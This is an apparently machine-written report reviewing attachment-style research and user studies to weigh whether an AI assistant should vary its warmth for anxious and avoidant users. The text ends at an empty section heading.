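# Tailoring an AI Assistant's Warmth to Anxious and Avoidant Attachment Styles

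## Attachment anxiety, attachment avoidance and assistant warmth

Attachment style is a person's habitual way of relating to the people they depend on for comfort and support. Psychologists describe it with two scores. Attachment anxiety is a lasting tendency to fear rejection and seek closeness and reassurance. Attachment avoidance is a lasting tendency to be uneasy with closeness and prefer relying on oneself. People low on both are securely attached. In this report, an "anxious user" is someone high in attachment anxiety, and an "avoidant user" is someone high in attachment avoidance.

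The concept of attachment style comes from research on families and couples. It now matters for AI assistants such as ChatGPT because people bring them worries about partners, friends and work, and developers decide how warmly the assistants reply. A caring reply might calm an anxious user, or it might teach them to keep seeking such replies. An avoidant user might find the same reply pleasant or intrusive. If the two groups react differently, a developer could adjust the assistant's warmth to each person. But "attachment style" and "warmth" are both less precise than they seem, and not every difference between the groups would justify the adjustment.

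### From infants to couples

The British psychoanalyst John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain why infants react so strongly to separation from their parents, crying, clinging and searching for them. He pointed out that many other mammals behave the same way, and argued that natural selection had favoured infants who kept a protector close. Psychoanalytic writers of the time saw the behaviour instead as an immature defence against emotional pain. In Bowlby's account, the child in effect keeps checking whether the attachment figure, the person who provides protection and care, is nearby, accessible and attentive. The child plays and explores if the figure is available, but otherwise grows anxious and looks, calls or follows until closeness returns.

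An attachment figure can serve as a safe haven, someone to turn to when frightened or upset, and as a secure base, someone whose dependable support makes it easier to try things. It is disputed whether a bond with a chatbot counts as attachment, but the distinction is still useful for assistants. A chatbot that soothes a user who is dreading a difficult conversation has served as a safe haven, but it has served as something like a secure base only if the user then has the conversation.

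Bowlby's colleague Mary Ainsworth turned these ideas into a laboratory procedure, the strange situation, in which a parent briefly leaves a 12-month-old and then returns. The University of Illinois overview *Adult Attachment Theory and Research* reports that about 60% of infants protest when the parent leaves and settle easily on the return. Up to 20% become extremely distressed and resist soothing, as if they wanted both to be held and to punish the parent. Another 20% or so show little distress and avoid the parent at the reunion, although measures of heart rate and stress hormones suggest that the separation distresses them too.

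In 1987 the psychologists Hazan and Shaver proposed that love between adult partners draws on the same system. They asked adults which of three short paragraphs described them best. About 60% chose the secure description, 20% the avoidant and 20% the anxious, roughly the same split as in infants. But a question with three options can only produce three types. In 1998 Kelly Brennan and colleagues gathered a large set of statements about relationships, analysed which answers went together, and found the two dimensions of anxiety and avoidance. Raby, Fraley and Roisman review the later evidence in *Categorical or Dimensional Measures of Attachment?*, including statistical tests designed to distinguish real categories from differences of degree. The data from infants' behaviour, adults' interviews and self-report questionnaires all fit two continuous dimensions better than a set of types.

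### What stress brings out

The two tendencies show most clearly when something goes wrong. *Adult attachment, stress, and romantic relationships* (Simpson and Rholes, 2017) describes how anxious people under stress stay focused on the threat, dwell on the worst outcomes and intensely seek closeness and reassurance, which often fails to calm them. Psychologists call this pattern hyperactivation because the person stays alarmed. Their partners may also tire of reassuring them, which anxious people can mistake for rejection.

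Avoidant people push distress out of awareness and try to manage alone, a strategy known as deactivation. In experiments that induced fear, highly avoidant people sought less comfort from their partners the more distressed they were. At airports, they touched a departing partner less and distracted themselves more than other people did. In a 1997 study, Fraley and Shaver asked adults to talk about losing their partner. Those high in avoidance and low in anxiety were as physically aroused as everyone else, as measured by skin conductance, but they could reduce this arousal when told to suppress their thoughts and feelings. People high in both avoidance and anxiety were less successful.

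Simpson and Rholes stress that anxious people are not always clingy and avoidant people are not always withdrawn. Anxious behaviour is mainly a response to threats to the relationship, while avoidant behaviour is a response to pressure to give or accept support, become more intimate or share deep feelings. A request for help with a spreadsheet involves none of these, so there is little reason to expect attachment style to matter much in most requests to an assistant. It may matter in the minority of conversations about something painful, where an avoidant user's brief, cool messages are poor evidence that the user is fine.

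### Measuring the two dimensions

Fraley, Waller and Brennan (2000), in *The Experiences in Close Relationships-Revised (ECR-R) Questionnaire*, set out 36 statements, 18 for anxiety and 18 for avoidance, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The anxiety items include "I'm afraid that I will lose my partner's love", and the avoidance items include "I prefer not to show a partner how I feel deep down". Some statements, such as "I rarely worry about my partner leaving me", describe low anxiety or avoidance, so the researcher subtracts their ratings from 8. A person's score on each dimension is the average of its 18 items. Many studies use a 12-item short form instead.

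In *Information on the Experiences in Close Relationships-Revised (ECR-R) Adult Attachment Questionnaire*, Fraley reports results from more than 17,000 people who answered online in the early 2000s. They averaged 3.56 on anxiety and 2.92 on avoidance, with standard deviations (the typical distance from the average) of 1.12 and 1.19. Fraley advises treating these norms with caution. The two scores correlated at .40, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People high on one dimension therefore tend to be somewhat high on the other, and a fair number are high on both, although researchers often present the dimensions as independent.

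Researchers often turn the scores back into types by splitting each scale at its median, the point with half the sample on either side, which produces four groups. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, used this method to describe 168 young ChatGPT users, and classified 27.4% as secure, 22.3% as anxious, 16.8% as avoidant and 33.5% as anxious-avoidant. The secure share is well below Hazan and Shaver's 60%, but that doesn't show these users were less secure, because a median split puts about half of any sample on the high side of each scale, however secure its members are. Wang and colleagues ran their main analyses on the unsplit scores, which avoids the problem.

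The cut also distorts comparisons between individuals. If it falls at 3.56 on anxiety, someone who scores 3.5 gets the same label as someone who scores 1.5, and a different label from someone who scores 3.6. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) shows that with normally distributed scores, a cut at the median shrinks a correlation to about 80% of its true size. In one simulated sample, the cut reduced a statistically significant correlation of .30 to .21, which was no longer significant.

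Worse, splitting two correlated scales into high and low groups can create a false effect. MacCallum and colleagues built a sample of 100 in which one trait predicted the outcome and a second trait, correlated with it at .50, added nothing to the prediction. After they split both traits at the median, the second showed a statistically significant effect. With anxiety and avoidance correlated at .40, a study of chatbot users that split both scales could attribute to avoidance an effect that belongs to anxiety. *The median split* (2015) defends the method for uncorrelated predictors, so its defense does not apply here. Fraley says there is no right way to assign people to attachment types, because there are no real types.

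### How far the scores hold over time and across relationships

An assistant that adjusted to attachment style would need that style to be fairly stable, as it mostly is among adults. In *Stability of Attachment Style in Adolescence*, Jones, Fraley and colleagues (2018) tested families once a year over five waves. The parents' scores at the first wave correlated with their later scores at .72 on average. For their children, who were about 14 at the start, the average was .42. Part of that gap may be measurement error, because the children filled in a short form that was less reliable in this sample than the parents' full version. But the direction of the difference fits the theory that attachment becomes more stable with age, and a teenager's label would go out of date sooner than an adult's.

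Attachment varies from day to day around a stable underlying level. In *Patterns of Stability in Adult Attachment*, Vicary, Fraley and colleagues (2011) found this pattern among 203 people measured daily for a month and 388 others measured weekly for a year. Life events can also shift the underlying level. In *Do life events lead to enduring changes in adult attachment styles?* (2021), a study of more than 4,000 people, half of the events examined were associated with an immediate change in attachment, and a quarter left a lasting change in the average person. Continuous scores are more stable than category labels. In *Developmental Processes Across the First Two Years of Parenthood*, Stern, Fraley and colleagues (2018) put the usual correlation between repeated continuous scores at .60 to .80, and note that other researchers have pointed out the low stability of categories. This instability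 is unsurprising, because a small change in score can move someone near a cutoff into a different category.

Consistency across relationships is weaker. Fraley's *Relationship Structures (ECR-RS) Questionnaire* presents a version that applies the same nine items separately to a mother, a father, a partner and a best friend. The overview from the University of Illinois gives correlations of about .20 to .50 between attachment to a parent and attachment to a partner. Even at .50, one score accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. A person who dreads losing a partner may feel quite secure with a parent, and a questionnaire about romantic partners may not capture how the same person will deal with software.

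### Five things that pass for warmth

When people call an assistant "warm", they can mean at least five different things, and a user could welcome some of them and suffer from others. Suppose someone writes, "She hasn't replied since lunch. Is she angry with me?" The replies below are invented.

| Component | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Friendly tone | "Happy to think this through with you." |
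| Validation of feelings | "Hours of silence are hard to sit with. It makes sense that you're uneasy." |
| Reassurance about facts | "She isn't angry. She's just busy." |
| Constant availability | No wording of its own: an answer comes within seconds, at any hour, however often the user asks |
| Relationship-seeking | "I hate to see you hurt. I'd never leave you waiting like that." |

A friendly tone and validation are both warmth in the strict sense, which means friendly, caring and validating wording. An assistant can use such wording without taking any view about the girlfriend. A cheerful greeting can still leave someone feeling unheard, because warm wording doesn't guarantee responsiveness, the psychologists' term for behaviour that makes a person feel understood, valued and cared for.

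In this case, the assistant has no grounds for reassuring the user about the facts. For an anxious user, such reassurance is also the reply most likely to reinforce a reassurance-seeking loop, in which relief fades, doubt returns and the user asks again. An assistant can validate the worry and still say that it cannot know what the girlfriend is feeling.

Constant availability is a feature of the service and would remain even if every reply were curt. Wang and colleagues observe that chatbots offer it without any risk of abandonment. This removes a fear for anxious users, but it also removes a limit on how often they ask the same question, since a human partner eventually tires of it and a chatbot does not. Constant availability also appeals to people who are not anxious. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, interviewed seven students,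 of whom three called themselves avoidant and none anxious. One student praised ChatGPT for being "instantly responsive". Some of the avoidant students used it so they didn't have to be vulnerable with a person. A sample of seven self-labeled students cannot establish a pattern, but it gives some reason to doubt that avoidant users want an assistant to keep its distance.

Relationship-seeking means behaviour that invites a personal bond, such as claiming to have feelings, self-disclosure and showing investment in the user. Of the five components, it comes closest to the pressure towards intimacy that Simpson and Rholes identify as a trigger for avoidant people. The invented reply also flatters the assistant at the girlfriend's expense, which is unhelpful to someone already afraid of losing her. An experiment that compares a "warm" assistant with a "cold" one while changing several of these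 components at once cannot show which of them caused any difference in the results.

### When a difference would justify tailoring

Attachment style moderates the effect of warmth if it changes the size or direction of that effect. The two kinds of change have very different consequences for design. Dusseldorp and Van Mechelen (2014), writing about medical treatments, call a difference in size a quantitative interaction and a difference in direction a qualitative one. In a qualitative interaction, more plainly called a crossover interaction, one style of response is best for one group and another style is best for the other. The table shows both kinds with invented scores, from 0 to 10, for how well users feel a week later.

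| Pattern | Users | Plain replies | Warm replies | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth helps both groups | Anxious | 5.0 | 7.0 | +2.0 |
| | Avoidant | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Crossover | Anxious | 5.0 | 7.0 | +2.0 |
| | Avoidant | 6.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |

When warmth helps both groups, everyone should get it, even if anxious users gain four times as much. A study could report a highly significant interaction in that case, but sorting users would only deprive some of them of a small benefit. There is reason to treat the groups differently only if the effect crosses over, so that warmth helps anxious users but leaves avoidant users worse off than plain replies do. A study therefore has to show this crossover as well as a significant interaction.

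Even with a crossover, tailoring helps only if the system classifies users accurately. With equal numbers in each group, warm replies for everyone would give the crossover users an average of 6.0, and perfect tailoring would give 6.5. If the system misjudged a third of each group, the average would fall to 6.0, the same as with warm replies for everyone.

Because attachment is a matter of degree, an analysis would look for the score at which the effect of warmth changes sign. If the benefit of warmth were 2.0 minus 0.5 times a person's avoidance score, it would reach zero at 4.0. That is about 0.9 standard deviations above the average in Fraley's online sample, so if scores were normally distributed, warmth would harm roughly 18% of people. If the slope were 0.3 instead, the effect would not reach zero until 6.7, a score almost nobody has. A rule that prescribes more warmth for anxiety and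 less for avoidance is also unclear for people high in both, who made up a third of Wang and colleagues' sample when scores were split at the median.

How warm the assistant should be with each group also depends on which outcome the study measures. Warm replies might leave both groups feeling better that evening but make anxious users more dependent on the assistant over the following months. Judged by mood that evening, everyone should get warmth. Judged by later dependence, perhaps only avoidant users should, which is the reverse of the usual intuition. Evidence that anxious people use chatbots more, or feel closer to them, doesn't settle either question, because it compares the groups using one kind of assistant and doesn't show how each would respond to another.

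## How partners and therapists adjust support to attachment style

Romantic partners and therapists have to comfort both people who fear rejection and people who dislike relying on anyone. Researchers have recorded what they do and how well it works. None of this research involved software, but it can show whether anxious and avoidant people should be treated differently from other people, and whether warmth is what should change.

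Partners adjust their support partly through what psychologists call partner buffering, which means regulating an insecure person's emotions and behaviour so that the person feels better and acts more constructively (Simpson and Overall, 2014, *Partner Buffering of Attachment Insecurity*). Buffering includes emotional support, advice about the problem, and "invisible" support, which is too discreet for the recipient to notice (Eller and Simpson, 2020, *Theoretical Boundary Conditions of Partner Buffering in Romantic Relationships*).

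Some of the ways partners buffer insecurity would help anyone. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Buffer Zone* describes a study of couples who were supposed to be cooling down after an argument. People who had been insecure since childhood found it harder to drop the argument. But if their partners recovered quickly, they became more positive too, and these couples were more likely to be together two years later. A partner can let an argument go without knowing anyone's attachment score, so this isn't tailoring, which requires a behaviour that suits only one attachment style.

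### Softening towards avoidant partners

Overall, Simpson and Struthers (2013), in *Buffering Attachment-Related Avoidance*, looked for such a behaviour in 180 heterosexual couples, most of them in their twenties. Each person named something they wanted the other to change, and the couple discussed each request for seven minutes on camera. Afterwards both watched the recording and rated how angry they had felt in each 30-second stretch. Coders who did not know the attachment scores rated how much the person asked to change withdrew and how much the partner "softened" the request. Softening included validating the other person's view, acknowledging progress, showing affection, making a friendly joke, holding back irritation and playing down the problem.

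Avoidant people got angrier and withdrew more than others when their partners pressed them to change. Each extra point of avoidance went with 0.40 points more anger when partners softened little, but almost no more (0.03 points) when partners softened a lot. The moment-to-moment pattern was similar but weaker. Highly avoidant people were slightly less angry during stretches when their partners softened more, and withdrew slightly less in the next 30 seconds.

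In the comparison between couples, people were less angry when their partners softened more, whether they were low or high in avoidance. For each additional point of softening, anger was 0.27 points lower among people low in avoidance and 0.70 points lower among highly avoidant people. A partner who doesn't know the other's attachment style would therefore still do well to use gentle wording.

Anxious people were also angrier than average, but softening did not reduce their anger in any of the analyses. Avoidant people in this study did respond to validation and affection, at least when someone wanted something from them. This is surprising given the common intuition that anxious people need warmth and avoidant people need distance.

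The researchers observed softening rather than assigning it, so partners could have softened because the other person was already calm. Overall and colleagues tested this possibility and found that anger did predict less softening afterwards. But the link was no stronger for avoidant people, so it cannot easily explain why softening mattered more for them.

They also doubt that softening always helps in the long run. Earlier research found that direct requests produced more change over time in most couples, probably because people often fail to notice indirect ones. An avoidant person may conclude from a soft request that they have won and need not change. This is a reason for an assistant commenting on a user's plan to use only some parts of softening. It can validate the user's view and acknowledge progress, but playing down a serious problem would mislead anxious and avoidant users alike.

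### The curved effect of practical support

People ask assistants for help far more often than assistants ask people to change, so studies of support are more relevant here than studies of requests for change. Until 2015, studies of support conflicted on avoidant people, with some finding that they reacted badly to a partner's support and others that a great deal of it calmed them. In *All or Nothing*, Girme, Overall and colleagues (2015) suspected that both results were right and that the effect of support followed a curve as the amount increased.

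They tested this in four studies with 298 couples. In the first, 61 couples discussed something each person wanted to change about themselves. Coders rated, from 1 to 7, how much practical support the partner gave (advice, information, suggested actions) and how much emotional support (reassurance, comfort, empathy). The other studies covered further discussions of personal goals, discussions of serious stressors, and daily life. The statistical model predicts a person's distress from the amount of support, S, and the person's avoidance, A:

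distress = b₀ + b₁S + b₂S² + b₃A + b₄SA + b₅S²A

The squared term lets the line bend, and b₅ lets the bend vary with avoidance. The curve turns where S = −(b₁ + b₄A) / [2(b₂ + b₅A)]. If b₂ + b₅A is negative, distress rises up to that point and falls beyond it.

Highly avoidant people showed this hump. In the first study, their distress rose with practical support until support reached 3.65, just under the average of 3.75, and then fell. Pooled across the studies, the link between avoidance and the shape of the curve had an effect size, on the same scale as a correlation, of .12 for distress, .21 for confidence in handling the problem and .27 for men's sense that the partner was controlling or critical. These effects are modest, and the one for distress is the least certain, because its confidence interval ran from .02 to .22 and the curve for depressed mood in the daily-life study appeared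 only in men.

Girme and colleagues explain the hump by avoidant people's expectations of others. In their account, a little help confirms the expectation that a partner will be half-hearted, which makes relying on the partner feel risky. Ample help is hard to dismiss, so the person can relax and use it. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure those expectations, and they note that correlational data cannot show that the support caused the change.

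If the curve is real, it undermines the simplest form of tailoring. A developer who made replies somewhat less helpful when a user showed signs of avoidance might move that user from the good end of the curve to its peak, where outcomes are worse. The study also found something close to a crossover. At high levels of practical support, highly avoidant men felt less controlled as support increased, while men low in avoidance felt more controlled. That pattern is a reason to give avoidant people more practical help rather than keep a distance from them.

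### Practical help and emotional comfort

The kind of support may matter more than the amount. In a 1997 experiment described by Girme and colleagues, Mikulincer and Florian randomly assigned partners to give practical or emotional support to people awaiting a stressful task. Avoidant people reported less fear and negative feeling after practical support, and more after emotional support. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a correlation between the support partners happened to give and how people felt.

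Other results are consistent with this but not conclusive. In Girme and colleagues' daily-life study, avoidant people reported a more depressed mood when they received more emotional support, while people low in avoidance did not. In the study of serious stressors, however, the hump appeared for emotional support instead of practical support, which suggests that a large amount of comfort can also help avoidant people when the need is great. In a 1992 study by Simpson and colleagues, supportive comments, including emotionally reassuring ones, visibly calmed avoidant women more than secure women.

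Practical help seems to be the safer way to start with an avoidant person, since emotional comfort sometimes works and sometimes backfires. This affects what the reply is about, but its tone can still be friendly. For example, an assistant can warmly help someone draft a difficult message to an estranged sister without first asking how the estrangement feels.

Neither kind of support did much to ease anxious people's distress. Across Girme and colleagues' four studies, they were more distressed than others whatever their partners offered. In daily life, they also distanced themselves from their partners more than others did when emotional support was low, but not when it was high. Withholding comfort could therefore do harm, even though offering more did not remove their distress.

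### How people read the same written note

In most couple research, partners give support in person, through facial expressions, voice and sometimes touch. In *Working Models of Attachment Shape Perceptions of Social Support* (Collins and Feeney, 2004), participants received support as short written notes, which is closer to how a text-only assistant gives it. Attachment researchers use "working models" to mean a person's expectations about whether others will help and whether they deserve that help.

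In the first of two studies, one partner in each of 95 couples had to prepare a speech that they were told students would watch and rate. The other partner, in another room, copied out a note the researchers had written, so the handwriting would be familiar. Some speakers read "just say how you feel and what you think and you'll do great". Others read a note that began "Try not to say anything too embarrassing", which could be taken as a joke or an insult. After the speech, they received a second note that was either clearly positive or a mixture of criticism and faint praise.

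Attachment style affected how people read the ambiguous notes but made no detectable difference to how they read the clearly supportive ones. Avoidant recipients reacted worse than others to the first ambiguous note and were more likely to think their partner had meant to hurt them. Anxious recipients reacted worse to the second. The wording of the notes mattered far more than the recipient's attachment style. Which version people received accounted for 43% of the variation in how positively they rated the first note, while avoidance accounted for about 6% of the variation in negative reactions to the ambiguous version.

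The ambiguous notes also seemed to affect how insecure people remembered an earlier conversation, which each couple had on camera for five minutes before the notes. Insecure people remembered their partner as less supportive in that conversation than secure people did, but only if they later received the ambiguous notes. Outside observers rated the partners of insecure people as somewhat less supportive overall, but that difference did not depend on which notes came later. Insecure people also gave worse speeches after an ambiguous note. Both findings are tentative, because the full interactions narrowly missed statistical significance and the people who rated the speeches knew which notes the speaker had received.

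In the second study, 153 partners wrote notes in their own words. Three independent raters scored the notes, so Collins and Feeney could compare how recipients with different attachment styles felt about notes of similar quality. Anxious recipients saw less emotional support in the notes and reacted more negatively to them. Avoidant recipients did too, but to a lesser degree. People high in both anxiety and avoidance felt least supported. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for relationship satisfaction and trust in the partner.

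These studies give a developer little reason to write coolly to avoidant users. Anxious and avoidant people reacted worse than secure people to terse or double-edged messages, while plain encouragement worked about equally well for everyone. However, only about half of the 95 recipients in the first study got supportive notes, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. The notes may also have mattered more than an assistant's reply would, because a careless joke from a boyfriend is stronger evidence about him than one from a chatbot is about anything.

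### Exaggerated affection and its cost

Partners of insecure people often know that a careless remark will hurt, so they watch what they say. In *Caution: Fragile!*, Lemay and Dudley (2011) found that people who see their partner as insecure conceal complaints and express more affection than they feel. This makes an anxious partner feel more valued and accepted, which is what matters most to them.

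That doesn't contradict Girme and colleagues' finding that support fails to calm anxious people, because the two studies measure different things. Reassurance about the relationship can make someone feel sure for the evening that a partner loves them and still leave them just as distressed about losing a job.

The performance is also hard to keep up. Overall and colleagues, citing Lemay and Dudley, warn that partners may grow dissatisfied after repeatedly trying to manage someone's insecurity, especially if the person neither notices the effort nor improves. Between people, excessive requests for reassurance can eventually strain the relationship the anxious person wants to protect.

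A man who tells his girlfriend that he missed her terribly may be exaggerating a real feeling. An assistant that wrote the same to an anxious user would be seeking a relationship, and it isn't established that the assistant has any feeling to exaggerate. Lemay and Dudley found that exaggerated affection makes insecure people feel accepted, but that finding alone doesn't justify an assistant telling users it missed them.

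### From calming someone to building security

A partner who calms an anxious person one day may have to do it again the next. Arriaga and colleagues (2018), in *Revising working models across time*, address this problem with the Attachment Security Enhancement Model, which distinguishes easing a moment of insecurity from changing the expectations that make such moments frequent.

The sequence begins with an event that sets off the insecurity, such as an unanswered message or a demand for closeness. Under the model, the partner should then respond to anxiety with "safe" strategies, which show that the bond is not under threat, and to avoidance with "soft" strategies, which reduce the pressure and leave the person room to decide. Once the person is calm, other experiences can begin to change their working models. An anxious person mainly needs to see themselves as competent and worthwhile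 without constant approval, while an avoidant person mainly needs to see other people as safe and even pleasant to depend on.

| | Ease the insecurity now | Build security over time |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | Make clear that the relationship is safe | Encourage independent goals and confidence in their own abilities |
| Avoidant person | Lower the pressure and respect their independence | Provide good experiences of closeness and of relying on someone |

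The support in each row changes over time. An anxious person first gets closeness and later encouragement to be independent, while an avoidant person first gets space and later closeness. A partner who only ever offers the support in the first column may avoid conflict for years without changing anything. Constant soothing could even hold an anxious person back, because they never learn that the worry passes without it.

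Some longitudinal evidence supports the second column. Girme and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Arriaga and others in which people who trusted their partner more became less avoidant over time. Feeling that the partner supported their personal goals predicted a later fall in anxiety but not in avoidance. This match with the model is encouraging, but the study tracked what couples already did rather than instructing them to follow the sequence.

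Changes of this kind may also stay within one relationship. *Fostering Attachment Security* (2020) notes that people can become more or less secure with a particular partner depending on their experiences together. If the same holds for software, a user might come to feel secure with an assistant but still worry just as much about a girlfriend. A developer therefore could not treat the user's security with the assistant as evidence that the user felt more secure with her.

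### Therapeutic distance

Psychotherapists have a similar idea about changing direction, which the American psychologist Brent Mallinckrodt calls therapeutic distance. It covers how openly client and therapist talk about themselves and how immediate, intimate and emotionally intense the sessions are. For *Experienced therapists' approach to psychotherapy for adults with attachment avoidance or attachment anxiety* (2009), Daly and Mallinckrodt asked 12 experienced therapists how they would treat two fictional clients, one anxious and one avoidant.

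The therapists would begin close to the emotional distance each client found comfortable, and treatment would consist largely of moving away from it. They would give the anxious client more contact and emotional support at first, so that the client felt safe and stayed in treatment. Then they would gradually step back and leave the client to cope with more frustration and make more decisions alone. With the avoidant client, they would start at a greater distance, perhaps by keeping to concrete problems, and move closer as the client came to tolerate it.

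An assistant that is always warm with anxious users and reserved with avoidant ones copies only the start of the therapists' approach. Over time, it would give both groups more of what they already seek. The full approach needs someone who remembers earlier sessions, can judge when the client is ready and will accept the client's displeasure.

The interviews record the beliefs of 12 skilled therapists discussing fictional clients, so they cannot show that the approach works better than treating all clients alike. Therapeutic distance also involves more than a friendly tone. A therapist can be kind throughout while varying how much they probe the client's feelings about the therapist.

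### Does attachment predict which therapy works?

Much of the therapy research addresses the simpler question of whether insecure clients do worse. Levy and colleagues' first meta-analysis, in 2011, pooled 14 studies with 1,467 patients. Attachment anxiety correlated with outcome at about −.22, so more anxious patients ended treatment in a somewhat worse state. Avoidance was almost unrelated to outcome, at about −.01. In *Adult attachment as a predictor and moderator of psychotherapy outcome* (2018), Levy, Kivity and colleagues extended the analysis to 36 studies and 3,158 patients. More secure patients again had better outcomes, and patients who became more secure during therapy also tended to improve more.

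Anxious patients might do worse in every kind of therapy, so neither result shows what a therapist should do differently. Levy and colleagues' preliminary evidence on attachment as a moderator suggested that insecure patients do better in therapies that focus on relationships.

Two randomised trials found clearer interactions between attachment style and type of therapy, but they do not support a simple rule. McBride and colleagues (2006) assigned 56 people with depression to cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on thoughts and habits, or to interpersonal therapy, which works on relationships. Patients who were more avoidant improved more with the cognitive therapy. This fits the couple research, where avoidant people often did better with practical help, but it is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that insecure patients need a focus on relationships. Tasca and colleagues (2006)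 compared two group therapies for binge eating. Patients who were more anxious did better in a group that worked on relationships, and those who were less anxious did better in a cognitive behavioural group.

The second trial reports a true crossover interaction, and both trials give some reason to think that attachment can affect which treatment suits a person. But the treatments differed in subject matter and technique, and neither trial varied the therapist's warmth between arms, so neither supports changing an assistant's warmth. Both trials also randomised patients without regard to attachment and looked for the interaction afterwards. A direct test of tailoring would randomise patients either to a therapy matched to their attachment style or to one chosen without regard to it, and then compare the overall outcomes of the two groups.

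### What carries over to an assistant

Much of the couple research depends on what the partner wants. In Overall and colleagues' study, avoidant people were angry because someone close to them was trying to change them. An assistant has no such stake in the user and gains no hold over them by helping, so its emotional support may be less threatening. Girme and colleagues suggest that avoidant people tolerate practical help better partly because they don't have to return affection or disclose their feelings. Users don't have to do either with an assistant, unless it acts as if they should. The evidence from human relationships is therefore a better argument against an assistant seeking a relationship with avoidant users than against it using a kind tone.

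The curved effect of support may not apply to an AI assistant either. Girme and colleagues argue that ample help works because it proves that a partner who might not have been there for someone really is. Users already know that an assistant will answer, and a long, thorough reply takes it no visible effort, so the reply proves little about its commitment. It might still help by solving the problem, but then it should help secure users as well. The curve could disappear or change shape, and only an experiment with an assistant would show which.

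The fact that an assistant never tires matters most for anxious users, because a partner's fatigue or the end of a therapy session can push a person to wait, think or ask someone else. In both the Attachment Security Enhancement Model and therapeutic distance, the helper eventually soothes less on purpose. Fatigue won't make an assistant do this, so a developer would have to build it in. If the assistant treats every conversation as the first, it will repeat the initial soothing for as long as the user keeps coming back.

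Text leaves out many of the cues that partners and therapists rely on. In Overall and colleagues' study, both coders and partners could see people look away and fall silent. Losing these cues is unlikely to affect both styles equally. *Mind the Gap* (2020) argues that anxious people voice their needs more, so their partners may understand them better, while the partners of avoidant people may never learn what those people need most. An assistant that sees only typed messages would face a greater imbalance, with much more to respond to from anxious users than from avoidant ones.

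## What surveys, interviews and chat logs show about users

People with anxious attachment use more emotional language with ChatGPT, but they do not send it more messages. Wang and colleagues at the University of Washington found this by comparing people's attachment scores with their typed messages and survey answers. Most other research on attachment and AI relies on self-reports.

### How attachment relates to experiences of ChatGPT

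Wang and colleagues surveyed 168 people aged 18 to 25 who had used ChatGPT at least ten times in the previous two weeks. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, between November 2024 and July 2025. Each person filled in a 12-item attachment questionnaire about romantic partners and rated 11 statements about ChatGPT from 1 to 5. The researchers tested whether the two attachment scores predicted these ratings, after accounting for age, gender and how often people used ChatGPT.

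| Experience | Example statement | Anxiety (β) | Avoidance (β) | Variation explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional engagement | "I feel emotionally understood when interacting with ChatGPT" | 0.43* | 0.01 | 13.5% |
| Trust | "I trust ChatGPT to provide accurate information for my needs" | 0.27* | −0.15* | 10.8% |
| Gains in self-efficacy | "I feel more capable of tackling complex tasks with ChatGPT's assistance" | 0.13* | −0.17* | 6.1% |
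| Changes in behaviour | "I modify my writing style based on ChatGPT's suggestions" | 0.19* | 0.03 | 4.6% |
| Worry about dependence | "I worry about relying too heavily on ChatGPT for tasks" | 0.18 | 0.02 | 2.0% |

A positive β means that people with higher scores on that dimension tended to agree more, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The last column is a safer guide than β to the strength of each link. Wang and colleagues call the βs standardised, which would put all five outcomes on the same scale, but the standard errors implied by their test statistics differ too much between outcomes for that to be right.

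Attachment anxiety was most strongly linked to emotional engagement. About 39% of participants said it was easier to share personal struggles with ChatGPT than with people, and agreement with that statement correlated with attachment anxiety at .44. Avoidance was not linked to emotional engagement. If avoidant people found ChatGPT's manner intrusive, they should have reported feeling less relieved and understood than others, but they did not.

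Avoidant users trusted ChatGPT less and reported smaller gains in self-efficacy (confidence in their own ability to do things). The trust question was about the accuracy of information, so the lower trust doesn't show that they were suspicious of a friendly tone.

The paper's introduction mentions "increased dependence" among anxious users, but the survey's only question on the subject was about worry over relying on ChatGPT for tasks. Neither attachment score significantly predicted the answer. The estimate for anxiety was nearly as large as the one for changes in behaviour but much less precise, and is compatible with anything from no link to one about twice as strong as estimated. People can also depend on something without worrying about it. Wang and colleagues are concerned that anxious users trust ChatGPT more and engage with it more emotionally without reporting significantly more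 worry.

### What anxious and avoidant users type

Of the participants, 105 supplied chat histories in English that were long enough to analyse. Wang and colleagues kept only messages of fewer than 20 words, to exclude pasted homework and code. This left 19,930 messages, which they ran through LIWC, a program that counts how many words fall into categories such as emotion or self-reference. They then averaged the results for each person so that heavy users did not dominate.

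People with higher attachment anxiety used more emotional words (a correlation of .31), both negative (.30) and positive (.28). They also used more first-person words such as "I" and "my" (.28) and more language about the future (.28). These correlations remained significant after a correction for testing about 80 features. No feature was reliably linked to avoidance. Neither anxiety (.05) nor avoidance (.08) predicted how many messages people sent.

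A correlation of .31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people, so it describes a group tendency but would be a poor way to identify individuals. Wang and colleagues stress that the pattern appeared even though most messages were about homework or information. But each person's average also included any emotional conversations, and a few exchanges about a breakup could have produced the whole difference. The researchers would have to analyse routine requests separately to show that anxiety affects those too.

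The researchers also read 200 messages themselves: 100 from ten people in the top quarter for anxiety and 100 from ten people in the top quarter for avoidance.

| Purpose of message | Anxious users | Avoidant users |
|---|---|---|
| Technical and homework help | 59% | 77% |
| Seeking information | 15% | 11% |
| Practical guidance | 13% | 5% |
| Self-expression | 13% | 7% |

One anxious user wrote about missing an ex and being unable to sleep, and another asked, "Can you please love me?" The avoidant users' messages classed as self-expression included asking what they would look like as a cartoon character and asking for a list of hobbies, so the category is much broader than emotional disclosure. The gap in self-expression between the two groups is only six messages in a hundred, which one or two people could account for. The comparison also excludes anyone in the top quarter for both anxiety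 and avoidance, the users for whom a simple tailoring rule would be least clear.

Even so, about three quarters of the anxious users' messages and nearly nine tenths of the avoidant users' were requests for information or for help with work. This fits Simpson and Rholes's account that attachment differences appear mainly under stress or pressure for intimacy. An assistant that adjusted its warmth to attachment style in every reply would mostly be doing so while helping with tasks such as essays and code.

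### Attachment anxiety and problematic use

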